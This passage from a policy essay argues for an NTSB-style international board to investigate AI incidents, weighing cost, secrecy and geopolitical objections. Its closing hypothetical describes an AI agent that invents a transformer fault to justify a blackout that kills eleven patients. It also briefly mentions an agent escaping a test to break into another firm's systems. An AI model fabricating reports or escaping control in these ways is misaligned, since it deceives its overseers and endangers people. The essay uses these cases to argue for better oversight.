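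Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the panel's preliminary report defines AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act" without mentioning the people who design them. The report says elsewhere that design and deployment decisions are the main drivers of harm, so the omission may be less deliberate than he suggests. But an investigator who borrowed the definition could end up finding that "the AI failed", which wouldn't tell a hospital which company should fix what.

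### Objections and replies

Critics can fairly ask how a board would explain AI failures when the causes have no agreed names. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found no agreed threshold for involving other countries either, and proposed one. Aviation investigators had also been examining crashes for decades before the industry set up a team in the late 1990s to agree on common categories, and it had thousands of investigations to base them on. An AI board could start with the three types of cause that Ezell and colleagues borrowed from aviation and revise them as it learned. It could also admit when it did not know the cause, as the NTSB did about Steve Barnes.

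Finding enough investigators would be harder. Many of the people who understand the most capable models work for the companies that build them, and a government salary is unlikely to tempt them away. The party system would partly solve this, because the board could borrow engineers from the developer but still make the final decision itself. In the hospital case, the hospital would also be a party, and would have a strong reason to challenge the developer if it blamed the oxygen sensor. But the NTSB does not let people claiming damages join as parties, so the board would need at least a few experts of its own to ask questions that neither the hospital nor the developer wanted asked.

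The cost need not be enormous. The NTSB's budget of $145 million works out at roughly:

$145,000,000 ÷ 1,300 ≈ $112,000 per new accident

If salaries and computing power made an AI investigation ten times as expensive, a board that investigated 50 serious incidents would need about $56 million a year.

Developers will also object that an investigation would expose their secrets, and managed access is a reasonable answer. Government secrecy is harder to deal with. The NTSB has no duty to investigate accidents that involve only military aircraft, and military authorities decide what to tell it about them. A similar AI board would have no right to the targeting records in the Minab school case. The US government may already be moving towards similar secrecy for AI incident reports. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says that in October 2026 the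 White House's AI task force put a senior defence official in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches and other incidents. This doesn't prevent publication, but a defence department is an odd choice to oversee reports meant for the public.

Companies might also hide incidents to avoid blame. The Future Society (2026) lists the difficulty of rewarding disclosure among the main unsolved problems in managing AI incidents. *Beyond Training* (2026) draws on aviation to recommend keeping reporting separate from liability, and the investigator separate from both the operator and the regulator. Otherwise, according to the paper, operators tend to suppress reports and regulators tend to politicise them. I think any protection from lawsuits should cover the board's conclusions and honest early reports but not the fault itself, so that the developer's candour doesn't prevent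 the dead woman's family from getting compensation.

Rivalry between the United States and China is the hardest objection to answer. The two countries can cooperate on an investigation. When a Boeing 737 crashed in southern China in 2022 and killed 132 people, American investigators took part under international rules and helped to recover data from the flight recorders. But more than three years later, the Chinese authorities had not published a final report. The United States has also limited outside inspections. When Congress approved inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it allowed the president to refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds, although the treaty gives the accused state no right to refuse. Either country would probably want a similar exception for its leading AI laboratories.

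A treaty could start without the United States and China. Thirty countries and the European Union have endorsed a Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, and The Future Society wants them to begin with rules that inspectors can verify. This would help build a body of trained inspectors, but it would not give them access to laboratories in San Francisco or Hangzhou.

Finally, a new body might duplicate existing ones. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) found that governance after a crisis works best when it uses existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. The NTSB can already investigate a crash involving a self-driving car, and a medical regulator can look into a faulty device. Sending a second team to compete with them would be wasteful. An AI board could lend them engineers and lead only the cases that no existing body covers, such as an agent that escapes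 from a test and breaks into another company's systems. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares nine existing systems and sets out seven design choices, including who reports, whether they can stay anonymous and what happens after a report. The right choices may well depend on the kind of AI incident.

### One blackout and three investigators

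A hypothetical incident shows where each kind of investigator's powers would end. An electricity company in Kenya uses an AI agent to distribute electricity in Nairobi. A developer in California built the agent, which runs on rented servers in Ireland. One night the agent cuts off a district for nine hours. The generators at two clinics run out of fuel, and eleven patients die. The agent recorded a transformer fault, but engineers find nothing wrong with the transformer.

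| Step | Special rapporteur | Kenyan accident board | Treaty inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a case | Yes, after a complaint from the families | Yes, because the law requires it | Only if a member state asks |
| Enter the control room | If Kenya and the company agree | Yes | Yes |
| Get the transformer's sensor data | If the company agrees | Yes | Yes |
| Get the agent's reasoning and test records | Stops here if the developer refuses | Stops here without help from Ireland or the United States | Yes, if both countries have joined |
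| Explain the failure | Not reached | Not reached | Only as far as needed to decide whether anyone broke the treaty |
| Get it fixed | Not reached | Not reached | Stops here, because member states decide what to do |

The special rapporteur writes to Kenya and the developer within a week. Suppose Kenya agrees to a visit, which it does not always do despite its standing invitation. The rapporteur interviews clinic staff and engineers, sees the transformer and reports that eleven people died after the agent recorded a fault that did not exist. The developer replies on the sixtieth day that it has found nothing wrong with its model. The rapporteur can publish the reply and explain why it is inadequate, but cannot check it.

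The Kenyan board, which has powers like the NTSB's, enters the control room the next morning. It takes the company's records and establishes that the sensor sent the correct reading. This rules out a faulty sensor, the explanation the developer would probably have preferred, so the error must have happened after the data reached the agent. But the agent's reasoning is on a server in Ireland and the test results are in California, and a Kenyan subpoena has no force in either place. An American board could demand the records, but it might have no authority to open a case because nobody died in the United States.

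An international agreement solved this problem in aviation. The country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries where its makers and operator are based can each send a representative with technical advisers. The NTSB was supporting more than 200 foreign investigations in this way in 2025. Under a similar agreement for AI, an American representative could have brought the developer's engineers and records to Nairobi, and the Kenyan board might have found the cause.

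The treaty inspector works under an imaginary treaty modelled on the chemical weapons treaty. Kenya has to request the inspection, and might hesitate if the developer's government is an important lender or ally. If Kenya does ask, and the United States has joined the treaty, the inspectors read the agent's reasoning on the developer's machines. They find that the agent invented the fault to justify protecting the transformer from a heavy load, and that the developer had seen the same behaviour in a test but had not reported it, although the treaty required it to.

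The inspectors tell the member states that the developer broke the rule, and the states start arguing about a penalty. Electricity companies in other countries are still running the same agent, and the treaty gives nobody the job of telling them what to change.
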